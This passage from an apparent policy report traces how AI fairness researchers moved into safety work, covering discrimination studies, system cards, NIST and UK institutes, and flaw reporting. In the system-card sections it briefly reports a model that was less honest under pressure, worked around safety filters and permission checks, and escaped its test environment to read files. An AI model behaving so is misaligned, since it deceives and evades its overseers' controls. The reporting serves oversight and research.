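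They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and traced where it came from, because the origin often suggests a remedy. If a model reveals somebody's phone number because the number was in its training data, the developer can remove such data, use a training method that limits what the model retains about any one person, or restrict who may use the model. But a remedy for one problem can worsen another. For example, measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups.

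The taxonomy listed fairness and misuse together, as proponents of the continuity account would recommend. It left out risks that depend on superintelligence or on abilities several years away, referring readers to the safety literature for some of them. Häggström considers these risks the proper subject of AI safety, so the project joined the two fields only where they already overlapped.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many published lists, used the 2021 group's work as its starting framework, partly because that work and its related papers were among the most cited the project had found. Weidinger and colleagues later built a framework for evaluating models on the same approach. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another member of the 2021 group, still listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation when she and Gyevnár published their study of the divide between the fields in 2026.

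### Two tests for discrimination

Anthropic's societal impacts team studies the effects of AI on people, and has also tried letting the public help write a model's rules. Deep Ganguli, who has led the team, was the last author of *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an early study of discrimination by language models. The paper adapted a method that social scientists use to study employers and landlords, in which two applications differ only in the applicant's race or sex.

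They had a language model propose decisions that people might one day hand to AI, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or go on a date. They kept 70, and worded each so that "yes" was the good outcome for the person concerned. Then they filled in nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups:

70 × 9 × 3 × 5 = 9,450 questions

For every question they recorded p, the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes". They compared each group with a 60-year-old white man:

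score = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the group − ln(p/(1 − p)) for the white man

A score of 0 means equal treatment. If the white man had a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 would mean a 73% chance for someone in the other group.

Claude favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and it disfavoured people over 60. The racial and gender effects were smaller when names replaced explicit labels, and the effect for Black names was no longer statistically significant. Emotional wording made the differences larger. Adding a statement that discrimination is illegal, or asking the model to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. Claude's answers before and after the addition had a correlation of about 0.92, so its other judgements changed little.

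Tamkin and colleagues suggested that the people who rated answers during training might hold different views from the median American voter, or that training against racism and sexism had gone too far. They did not try to settle when favouring a disadvantaged group is wrong. Their analysis also estimated the effects of race and gender separately, so it could miss a pattern that affects only one combination of the two, such as the errors on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. It measured only the model's answers, which a loan officer might follow or ignore. They warned that a good result would not be enough to justify using a model for high-stakes decisions.

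Adam Kalai and Alex Beutel studied fairness in machine learning before joining OpenAI and continued to study it there. Kalai, then at Microsoft Research, co-wrote a 2016 paper on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". At Google, Beutel studied how to train fairer classifiers. At OpenAI, both worked on a study of whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names.

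*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examines fairness toward the person using the system. Most earlier research, including the work on COMPAS, concerned people whom a system judges on someone else's behalf. The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a résumé, and had OpenAI's models answer the same prompts for users with different names.

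A second model, GPT-4o, then looked at pairs of answers without knowing which name had received which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance alone produces some such pairs, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that ran the opposite way:

net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs

One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picked each meaning half the time for both women and men, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, for a net rate of 0. If it chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, 36% of pairs would match the stereotype and 16% would reverse it, for a net rate of 20%.

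The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats for every model tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks. When GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, was asked to write a story, its rate exceeded 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Accuracy and other measures of quality did not differ significantly between groups. The researchers also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large as it was afterward.

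The results for race are less reliable. When people rated a sample of the pairs, their average judgements correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.67 for Black and white users and 0.34 for Hispanic and white users. Even a low rate can affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, although ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

Kalai's and Beutel's careers fit the continuity account, since both kept studying bias after changing employers. Both used quantitative methods, which probably made it easier to keep their subject. Their study led OpenAI to add internal evaluations to help its teams track and reduce the bias. But a company can track bias without using the results to decide whether to release a model.

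### Bias in current system cards and safety frameworks

AI companies now publish two main kinds of safety document. A system card reports the tests on a particular model, in a format developed partly from documentation that Mitchell, Gebru and others had proposed. A safety framework states in advance which findings require stronger safeguards or a halt.

Bias tests remain in some system cards. A recent card from Anthropic includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one such question, an Asian man has been caught with heroin and a Black man is his drug counsellor. A model that names the Black man as the drug user has relied on a stereotype instead of the stated facts. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported results on bias and integrity similar to those of earlier models. xAI's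 *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups its safety tests under malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities such as hacking and knowledge of weapons, with no main category for discrimination.

In these documents, the word "bias" has also come to mean political bias. The Anthropic card that includes the stereotype questions also reports tests of political even-handedness, which Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on Anthropic's test, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, and ahead of GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Fortune (2025), which reported the scores, linked the companies' interest to the Trump administration's procurement rules and to the business risk of complaints about bias. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias with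 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. Political balance is reasonable to test, but a model that treats both parties evenly could still apply gender stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

Companies' safety frameworks cover discrimination less. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from high-impact capabilities and the capability levels at which a model could pose them. Silva and Oduro found that companies' frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. They name two exceptions. In NVIDIA's framework, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms that can come from ordinary use.

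The difference matters because some triggers require a company to act. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, so its framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. DeepMind's 2021 list of 21 risks included help with cyberattacks and listed discrimination first, but under most frameworks no result on discrimination would delay a release.

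A company could still delay a model through its ordinary product reviews, and Google says its framework complements other responsibility practices. But when Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions for its own app, and left improvements in training for later. This suggests that a company might be more likely to respond to a poor bias score with a similar repair than with a delay. Without a published threshold, outsiders could not tell whether a company had released a model it should have held back.

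### Access and its price

Researchers at a company can run tests that nobody else can. Eloundou and colleagues could use private conversations and compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They also explained how outsiders could repeat the name test through Custom Instructions, a feature in which users describe themselves to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT can also pick up a name through its Memory feature, and with GPT-4o mini the stereotype rates were about twice as high with Memory as with Custom Instructions. An outsider relying on Custom Instructions would therefore have underestimated the problem, although the two methods largely agreed on which tasks were worst.

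David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. Some feel that research without this access is less relevant. But access varies within companies, and some employees reported having little more than academics.

In return, the employer has a say in what researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but thought this would probably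 be harder now. Hilton studied reinforcement learning, which gave the company less reason to worry about bad publicity than research on its products' faults would have.

If the anonymous account is typical, the discrimination studies that companies publish are a selected sample. Both studies described here had reassuring results: one found that simple instructions removed most of the bias, and the other found very low rates of it. Outsiders cannot know whether less favorable studies went unpublished or were never started. Still, Anthropic did publish evidence that its own model discriminated by race, gender and age, so companies do not withhold every unfavorable finding.

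Fairness researchers inside these companies still study fairness and now have better data, but their employer decides what to do about the results. Gebru reached a similar view of Google's diversity efforts. In her last email to colleagues there, she told them to stop writing documents and to think about what pressure could come from outside. Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had first forced technology companies to report how diverse their staff were.

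## Fairness researchers in government institutes and outside evaluators

Governments and independent evaluators can both put pressure on AI companies, and both have hired or consulted fairness researchers. Public bodies publish their mandates, so it is easier to tell when their priorities changed than when a company's did.

### From bias to ARIA at NIST

The US government's work on AI bias developed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which produces measurement methods and voluntary standards. Reva Schwartz, a research scientist with a background in linguistics, led the work. In 2022, she and others wrote guidance that attributed bias to institutions and human judgement as well as to data and code. In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives voluntary advice to organisations that build or use AI. It lists fairness alongside safety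 and security among the qualities of a trustworthy system.

In 2024 NIST started a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to turn the framework's advice on measurement into actual tests. Schwartz led this too, according to an interview in AFCEA's *On Point*. When NIST announced ARIA, Schwartz said that laboratory performance alone could not show a system's impact. The programme tests an application at three levels:

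1. Evaluators check whether it can do what its developer claims.
2. Red-teamers try to make it break its own rules.
3. Members of the public use it for ordinary tasks, and evaluators study what happens.

In one scenario from the pilot, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting confidential information. An application might pass the first test and still fail the third, because ordinary users ask things that engineers didn't anticipate. The results feed into a score, the Contextual Robustness Index, which the law firm Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* describes as the programme's measuring instrument.

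Fairness researchers set the agenda at NIST more clearly than at any other public body in this section. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) lists Rumman Chowdhury as an author and NIST associate. It appeared nineteen months after Twitter laid off the ethics team she had directed. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), a longer document published that December, does not list her. The team described in NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* had backgrounds in psychology, human-computer interaction and the humanistic social sciences as well as computer science.

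Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, published in November 2025, that five organisations had submitted seven applications to the pilot, enough to try out a procedure but too few to compare kinds of system. Schwartz did not co-write that report, but the work has continued. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this type. Four of its seven authors had worked on the first draft plan in 2024, and two of them, Kristen Greene and Patrick Hall, had also worked on the 2022 guidance on bias.

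### The US AI Safety Institute

NIST presented ARIA as support for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced in 2023. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted its evaluations to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence in the AI systems of America's adversaries. *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* adds that the center had the commercial aims of preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and securing American dominance of international AI standards.

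It is odd to leave discrimination out of a list of "demonstrable" risks. Buolamwini and Gebru had demonstrated it in commercial products seven years earlier, with error rates that anyone could check, while nobody had yet traced a chemical attack to a chatbot. The strength of the evidence therefore cannot explain the omission, but national security and trade can. Lutnick's examples also left out loss of control, which Häggström considers the central risk in AI safety. Here a government put security and industrial policy ahead of both safety and ethics, which differs from the displacement account, in which safety pushes ethics aside.

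In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Hiring in Britain

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which said it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Its advisory board covered AI research and national security. In their Edinburgh Futures Institute article, Vallor and Luger complained that the government was passing over people who already knew a good deal about the subject. They named as examples FAccT, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society.

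The institute later employed people from both of these British organisations. Andrew Strait had written Google's moderation policies on hate speech, terrorist content and child safety, and had then managed ethics initiatives at DeepMind. He next became an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to his profile there. Hannah Rose Kirk had worked on detecting offensive memes and hate speech written with emoji, according to Oxford Sparks' *Hannah Rose Kirk*, and had been a data scientist in the Turing Institute's online safety team. The Oxford Internet Institute lists bias and fairness among the subjects of Kirk's publications. It also says that Kirk works at the renamed AI Security Institute and is currently interested in how to align AI with the values of diverse populations and how AI's social and psychological abilities might threaten people's autonomy.

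Kirk's career gives some support to the continuity account. Hate speech and chatbots that win users' trust and then steer them are both problems of how language affects people. But the people at risk have changed from members of targeted groups to users in general.

Strait and Kirk also co-wrote, with ten others, a paper on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, the subject furthest from their earlier work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on such "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. According to the paper, researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits in another kind of agent, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The paper does not dismiss the risk, and it recommends ways to study it more rigorously.

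A fairness researcher would recognise the complaint, since disputes about COMPAS also centred on what exactly a number measured. The paper shouldn't be credited to the fairness community, though, because its first author, Christopher Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist, and the comparison comes from the history of psychology. The paper does show that someone with Strait's or Kirk's background could join an argument about the central claims of AI safety from inside a government institute, although neither of them appears to have set the institute's priorities.

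The institute also funds researchers elsewhere. Florence Enock, a social psychologist at Oxford, studies online harms and people's experiences with AI. The institute pays for Enock's randomised trial of how long-term use of language models changes the way people see and judge others, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Florence Enock*. A grant from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust pays for Enock's work on social biases in how people report hate and abuse. This division of funding matches the one ministers set out in 2025, though one researcher's grants are weak evidence about policy.

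### "It will not focus on bias"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would study the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Its statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" drew most of the criticism.

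In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had earlier worked on societal issues.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was already dealing with bias through other programmes. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no evidence of this. On the same day, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the team's work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts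 as bias and discrimination.

These texts differ slightly. "Will not focus on" sets a limit, whereas "doesn't centre on" describes the usual practice and leaves room for some minor work on bias. If the second version is right, the institute gave up little in February 2025 because it had never done much work on bias.

Critics took the first version seriously. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Strait's former employer, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute objected more to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, warning that frontier models have security weaknesses and could endanger the services that adopt them.

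Leaving bias to others is reasonable if they have the means to study it, since an institute that tries to cover everything may do none of it well. But a grant competition does not give its winners early access to unreleased models, which is the institute's great advantage. The two subjects are also harder to separate than Kyle's letter implies. Silva and Oduro point to six years of research showing that filters for toxic language and hate speech, and sometimes alignment training itself, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These filters are safeguards, and an institute that tests only whether they stop dangerous requests would miss the harm to people whose speech they wrongly block.

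A government reorganisation has also weakened Kyle's reason. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that was supposed to be handling bias. According to the Institute for Government, the department's science work went to an enlarged business department, its digital services to the culture department, and its AI work to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The fairness programmes may have survived the move, but the arrangement Kyle described, with one minister responsible for both halves, has ended.

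In October, HM Treasury promised the institute an extra £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), as part of a security package that also included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. The institute's leaders have come partly from the security services. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director, and Transformer thought in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* that his appointment would cement the focus on national security. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

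A researcher like Kirk can still study harm to people at the AI Security Institute, as long as the harm is manipulation. The institute's job advertisement for a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* describes a Societal Impacts team that studies how frontier systems influence what people believe and decide. The work featured on the institute's website includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, alongside a comparison of models' hacking abilities.

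### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

Fairness researchers had a more direct part in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments asked for it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but its writers had full discretion over the content. The list of authors in Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, includes several people from research on the social effects of AI:

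- Deborah Raji, who with Dobbe had re-examined *Concrete Problems* through real accidents
- Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies fairness in machine learning
- Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who works on AI in developing countries
- Emma Strubell, also at Carnegie Mellon, known for estimating the energy cost of training language models
- Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who has studied how open AI companies are about their models

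All but Strubell were already listed as contributors to the interim version of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024). The full report's acknowledgements list Vallor and Strait among those who gave comments. Vallor had publicly criticised the British government's approach little more than a year earlier.

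The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had an eight-page section on bias, compared with ten pages for loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped the bias section and several others.

| Type of risk | Sections in 2025 | Sections in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
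| Malfunctions | Reliability, **bias**, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

A footnote in the 2026 edition confirms that its scope is narrower than that of the earlier edition, which covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In his foreword, Bengio explained that, after consultation, the writers had chosen to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is most uncertain and a careful review is therefore most useful. He also wanted to complement the work of other bodies, including the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI. Kyle had argued much the same a year earlier, saying that somebody else would cover bias.

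Of the five researchers listed above, only Bommasani was on the writing team in 2026. It is tempting to read this as a purge, but turnover was high in general. Of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group, 13 stayed on the team and 15 left. If chance alone had decided who stayed, the probability that no more than one of these five would remain is

P = [C(15,5) + 13 × C(15,4)] / C(28,5) = 20,748 / 98,280 ≈ 21%

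where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. That is roughly one chance in five, so the departures by themselves prove nothing. The change of scope is better evidence, and it may also explain some of the departures, since a report without a section on the environment has less need of Strubell.

Other people from the same circles worked on the 2026 edition. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had worked on DeepMind's 2021 list of risks, joined the writing group. Shalaleh Rismani, a co-author of Bo's survey of safety and ethics researchers, became one of four core writers. Dobbe reviewed the text informally, and Alondra Nelson remained a senior adviser. In 2025, researchers with a sociotechnical outlook had helped decide what counted as a safety risk. They still contributed to the 2026 edition, but had fewer of their own subjects to write about.

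### Independent bodies

The Partnership on AI combined the two fields early. Its safety programme supported McGregor's incident database and built SafeLife, a simulated environment for training agents to avoid damaging their surroundings, a problem *Concrete Problems* illustrates with a robot and a vase. According to its *Safety Critical AI*, the Partnership published six recommendations in 2021 for anticipating harm before releasing research, and Meta cited them when it released its language model OPT-175B. In 2022, with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, it brought together conference organisers and AI ethics researchers to discuss how well ethics reviews of papers were working. Ethics researchers mostly had an advisory role in this work. Member companies can ignore the Partnership's recommendations, and Meta's citation does not show that it followed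 them.

Chowdhury, a fairness researcher, set the agenda at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit she co-founded. It helped run a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, where more than 2,200 people tried to make eight companies' language models misbehave. Participants had 50 minutes each and needed no training in bias or security. They could choose tasks from both areas, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to make discriminatory claims.

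The event produced over 17,000 conversations, but these cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because everyone there was trying to make it fail. They are useful because a large and mixed crowd can find a variety of failures. Theodora Skeadas of Humane Intelligence also helped write the interim report and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

AVERI, the institute that McGregor co-founded, promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, heads it. Neither he nor McGregor came from fairness research. That community contributed its methods, through the example of *Gender Shades*, whose auditors were independent of the companies they tested.

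The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference on AI safety and AI ethics. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey respondents through the 2026 meeting because, unlike FAccT, it attracts many technical safety researchers. Of the 93 respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 philosophical or other normative work. These proportions are only a rough guide to who attends, since they also sought out people from under-represented areas.

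Roytburg and Miller addressed their study to this association and proposed shared research programmes and venues to remedy the divide. Shared venues may be easier to establish than shared research programmes. Even in a sample drawn largely from a conference meant to mix the fields, technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than the others did.

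## Documentation, audits and measurement applied to frontier models

Fairness researchers can influence how companies test frontier models without joining a safety team, if the testers adopt their methods. But a resemblance between two methods is weak evidence that one came from the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field may rediscover the other's tools without citing them, and both fields have borrowed from psychology, security and safety engineering.

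### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. Its nine authors, including Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, presented the idea at FAT* in January 2019. They took the format from older industries. Electronics makers supply datasheets with components, and makers of food and toys print warnings on the packet.

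As fairness researchers, they also demanded results broken down by group and by combination of groups. They illustrated the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were all men. The judges nevertheless concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women, because it had hired many women and many Black people.

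One of their two sample cards describes a smile detector meant for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photographs, but unsuitable for judging emotions. When it labelled older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A buyer could learn this from the card before using the product. Model cards later became common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Hugging Face, Mitchell's later employer, offers a tool for writing them.

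In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The table compares the card with the fields that Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

| 2019 model card | 2026 system card |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, intended users and uses to avoid | General use for Fable 5.1, vetted users for Mythos 5.1, and a link to a policy on prohibited uses |
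| Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change the results | No separate section |
| Metrics and test data, with reasons for choosing them | A description with each test |
| Training data, with the balance of groups where possible | A few paragraphs on sources and filtering, with no balance of groups |
| Results for each group and combination of groups | One set of scores, covering all groups, on a test of stereotypes |
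| Ethical considerations and caveats | Weaknesses discussed under each topic |
| No field | Weapons, hacking, autonomy, alignment and the model's own welfare |

The breakdown by group, which fairness researchers contributed, has shrunk the most. Anthropic devotes about three pages to demographic bias, 49 to alignment and 27 to model welfare. Some of the change was unavoidable, because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model the way they could for a smile detector. Secrecy explains less of it, because Mitchell and colleagues expected companies to keep some training data private and still asked them to publish the basic distribution of groups.

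The system card also includes information that had no place in a model card. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When the company used the model internally, the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored cases. These tests draw more on security and safety research than on fairness research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the next system card, for version 5.2, keeps the same order of dangerous capabilities, then hacking, then safeguards.

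Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards served practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A card a hundred times as long is unlikely to have helped those people. Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty, and recommended outside audits as a complement.

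### Testing with and without the developer's permission

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru needed a public interface and photographs with known labels. Fairness researchers still work this way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent outside audit of LinkedIn's talent search for racial and gender bias. Outsiders can measure what a frontier model's customers receive, but often cannot tell why. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The reason for the refusal matters if someone later finds a way around the filter.

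To tell these cases apart, a tester needs access to unreleased versions of the model. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself but also invited outside organisations to test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. It says their findings help it decide whether to launch.

| | Outside audit of a product | Test with the developer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A public interface and test items | An agreement, and often unreleased or unguarded versions |
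| Usual timing | After release | Before release |
| What it measures | What users get | What the model could do if safeguards failed |
| Who chooses the subject | The auditor | The developer, at least in part |
| Main weakness | Hidden causes and unannounced changes | Dependence on the developer |

Even without special access, the way an auditor reaches the model can change the result. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 percentage points) through the developer interface and 94% of the time (±7 points) in Anthropic's own app. The app gives the model standing safety instructions, while customers using the developer interface have to add any such instructions themselves. An auditor who reported only the model's name would omit which interface was used, the fact that best explains the score.

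Testers invited by a developer can learn things no outsider could, but the arrangement also gives the developer influence over how the findings are described. Longpre and colleagues distinguish first-party testing by the developer, second-party testing by contractors and third-party testing by independent researchers. Invited testers fall somewhere between the last two. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident but chose the published severity rating, "low", itself. Buolamwini and Gebru described their findings in their own words, but a tester who wants access to the next model may word theirs more cautiously.

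In their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and others called for a dependable way for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI without an invitation. The paper helped to establish a broad definition of a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if the policy is only implied. Under this definition, a chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men has a flaw even if the company never published a rule about salary advice.

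The idea comes mainly from computer security. For about three decades, researchers who found a weakness in software have told the maker privately and allowed time for a fix before publishing. Many companies pay for such reports through bug bounties, and some promise not to sue people who search in good faith, a protection known as a safe harbour. *Gender Shades* also gave its results to the companies it audited before making them public. Security researchers contributed standing arrangements, so that each auditor doesn't have to negotiate new terms.

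Fairness researchers have tried to extend bounty programmes to the harms they study. In 2021, while Rumman Chowdhury directed its ethics team, Twitter offered a bounty for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and the group Queer in AI organised one on harms to queer people. But according to Longpre and colleagues, many of the AI companies' current programmes pay only for security weaknesses and exclude bias and misinformation. A person who reports biased salary advice, for example, may have to use a general complaints form.

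Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by companies, security agencies and public databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed some form of public disclosure and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a non-profit that works on security for the US government. Many researchers did not know that the companies' forms existed. Others who had found a flaw in several companies' models would have had to fill in a different form for each.

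Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a single form developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal.
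3. Otherwise, it asks only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30, including the model's version and how the reporter reached it.
4. The reporter downloads the result or sends it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases.

Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database and Avijit Ghosh, who had worked on a 2021 audit of software that screens job candidates, contributed to both papers. Their involvement supports the continuity account, but the methods they adapted were designed for conventional software, where a weakness is usually either present or absent. A language model may give a bad answer once in fifty attempts, and its developer may change the model before anybody can reproduce the answer. Organisers at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention therefore asked for statistical evidence. Participants received a model card stating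 what the model was supposed to do, showed how often it failed, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs. In the trials so far, security researchers used it to report flaws they had already found. A company can also receive a perfect report and do nothing, and many of the forms don't make clear whether or when the reporter may go public to put pressure on the company.

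### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Better access does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities that can't be observed directly, such as personality, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to fairness in a 2021 paper. For example, the reoffending data in the COMPAS dispute recorded new arrests, and not every crime leads to an arrest. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even if they behave like everyone else.

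Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extended the argument to generative AI. Their co-authors included Jacobs and two early fairness researchers, Solon Barocas and Alexandra Chouldechova. They complained that machine learning researchers often jump from a vague concept straight to a test, and recommended four separate levels, adapted from political science. Their example is text that demeans social groups:

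1. **Concept.** People mean many things by "demeaning", and there are many groups it could apply to.
2. **Definition.** The researchers choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease.
3. **Instrument.** They write instructions for the people who will mark the text, train them, and decide how to add up the marks.
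4. **Score.** They collect a sample of the model's answers and count the patterns.

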